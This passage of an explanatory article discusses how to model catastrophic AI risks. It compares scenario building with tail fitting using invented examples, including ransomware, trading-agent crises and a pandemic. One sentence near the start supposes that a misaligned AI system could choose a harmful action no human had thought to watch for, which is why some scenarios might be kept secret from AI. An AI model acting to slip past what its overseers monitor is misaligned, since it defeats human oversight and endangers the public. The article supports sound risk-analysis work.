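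Even if the numbers are poor, setting out events in order can help identify where someone could intervene. In one story, a terrorist gets an AI system's help to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Someone could have stopped the attack at several points, such as when the terrorist first asks the AI system for help. Publishing such stories is risky because attackers can read them too. Carpenter and colleagues also suggest keeping some of them secret from AI systems, since a misaligned one might choose an action no human had thought to watch for.

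### From four stories to one curve

An analyst can turn scenarios into an exceedance curve by taking each size of loss and adding up the yearly rates of all the scenarios with losses at least that large. The four scenarios below are invented.

| Scenario | Yearly rate | Loss | Expected yearly harm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update stops a widely used AI agent | 5% | $1 billion | $0.05 billion | 0.8% |
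| AI-assisted ransomware hits hospitals and banks | 1% | $20 billion | $0.2 billion | 3.2% |
| AI trading agents set off a financial crisis | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 16% |
| AI helps someone cause a pandemic | 0.01% | $50 trillion | $5 billion | 80% |

Expected harm is $6.25 billion a year, and the rarest scenario supplies 80% of it. The exceedance curve looks like this:

| Loss of at least | Yearly rate | Average wait |
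|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6.11% | 16 years |
| $20 billion | 1.11% | 90 years |
| $1 trillion | 0.11% | 909 years |
| $50 trillion | 0.01% | 10,000 years |

These four points lie close to a power law with a ξ of about 1.7, near the value that Cirillo and Taleb found for epidemics. Here, though, the power law comes from four unrelated causes and the numbers chosen for them, and adding a fifth scenario could bend the curve. Someone fitting a tail to the losses recorded in this imaginary world would have little data. A 30-year record would contain one or two faulty updates on average and would have only a 3% chance of including a financial crisis or a pandemic.

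The total depends heavily on the estimated rate of the pandemic. Expected harm falls to $1.75 billion if that rate is 0.001% a year and exceeds $51 billion if it is 0.1%. Writing scenarios doesn't remove the sensitivity to extreme events that any heavy-tailed average has, but it does show which estimate most needs scrutiny.

The steps in the curve are artificial, because each scenario has a single loss. In reality, one ransomware attack might cost $10 billion and another $100 billion. An analyst can give each scenario its own distribution of losses and add the results:

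yearly rate of losses above y = λ₁P(Y₁ > y) + λ₂P(Y₂ > y) + …

Suppose losses in the ransomware scenario start at $10 billion and follow a power law with a ξ of 0.5, which keeps their average at $20 billion. One attack in 25 then costs more than $50 billion, and the yearly rate of losses above $50 billion from all four scenarios rises from 0.11% to 0.15%. This combination takes the causes and their rates from the scenarios and the spread of damage within each cause from the statistics of extremes. It would also fill the gap that Murray and colleagues identified in their simulations.

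A regulator could then compare the curve with a limit, such as a maximum annual chance of 0.05% for losses of $1 trillion or more. The curve puts that chance at 0.11%. Almost all of the excess comes from the trading agents, so the regulator could restrict their share of the market until that scenario's rate fell to 0.04%. A government that wanted to reduce expected harm would probably start with the pandemic. Neither could tell from a fitted tail which scenario to address first.

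### What each approach leaves out

The most serious fault of building scenarios is that the list may leave out some dangers. Even if every estimate is right, the total is only a lower limit on the risk, since each new scenario can only raise the curve. Engineers sometimes account for missing scenarios with a "leak" term, a small probability that the outcome happens through a route not included in the model. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity.

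Its way of choosing scenarios also favours attacks that were common in the past. Murray and colleagues defend this by arguing that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is more plausible for ordinary losses than for the largest ones, and attacks can change a lot within a year. Jackson, Raman and colleagues report that in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a state-backed espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

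Fitting a tail requires less imagination than building scenarios, because a company records its losses whatever caused them, even if it never thought of that kind of failure. But this advantage applies only to causes that have already produced some losses.

Detail can make a scenario more convincing while making it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Dark speculation relies on detail of this kind. An attack on a particular street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday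 has almost no chance of happening, so the story has to represent a whole class of attacks. Two underwriters who picture different classes will give different rates for the same story.

Scenario models can also introduce errors when they multiply estimates together. SaferAI's experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps. But the model leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easy crimes attract more criminals. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, one with 100 attackers who each have a 1% chance of success and one with 1,000 attackers who each have a 10% chance. The average number of successes is about 50, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives only about 30.

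Errors that affect every scenario at once are worse. If tests understate a new AI model's ability, every estimate that depends on its benchmark scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others once someone includes it in the risk model. A tail fitted to actual losses avoids this problem, since attackers use the AI model's real ability whatever it scored in a test. However, the fitted tail changes only after the losses have happened.

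### How would anyone know if a model is right?

Nuclear engineers can compare some of their estimates with decades of equipment failures. For AI, Murray and colleagues describe two kinds of check. The first is to see whether independent methods agree, which is useful, though the methods could agree and still be wrong. The second is to predict something measurable before it happens. One of their models covers ransomware attacks in which criminals both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. It implies a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI can solve every task on one of the benchmarks, and that rise should be large enough for security companies to notice.

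Even then it would be hard to say what caused a rise, because AI systems, attackers and defences all change at once. Murray and colleagues therefore also want to register predictions for controlled experiments that compare people with and without AI, like the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. These checks apply to single steps and common losses, so passing them is little evidence about a pandemic with a rate of 0.01% a year.

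Jackson and colleagues describe validation as one of several open questions in their workshop paper. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure a risk model's quality, how to track its assumptions, how much of the range of possible harms a set of models should cover, or who should build and check the models. Some of these questions can't be answered without data that doesn't exist yet, while others are disagreements about concepts or require institutions that nobody has set up.

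More data won't settle some choices, such as how finely to divide a scenario. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, and they show defenders where to act. But an expert who judges a large step, such as whether a state-backed group could get into a company's network, can draw on experience of every way in. Once the analyst divides that step into particular methods, the estimate leaves out any method missing from the diagram. Experts may also picture different methods for the same small step, so the combined result describes an attack none of them had in mind.

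Proponents of each approach already see a need for the other. Touzet and colleagues argue that estimates need scenarios to give a full picture of the risk, and that scenarios can't support decisions about trade-offs without estimates. They list better methods for dependence and tail risk among the main technical needs. Perrier, who proposed the tail-and-threshold model for AI, is a co-author.

The work also has to be repeated as AI systems change, and at present they change faster than a panel of nine volunteers can re-estimate their effects. A single SaferAI scenario can take up to a month of part-time effort from people who know both AI and cybersecurity, and the result depends on benchmarks that stop being informative once AI systems solve every task. Jackson and colleagues conclude that progress will require independent evaluation, rules about how much of each risk model to disclose and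 to whom, and organisations that can keep the models up to date.
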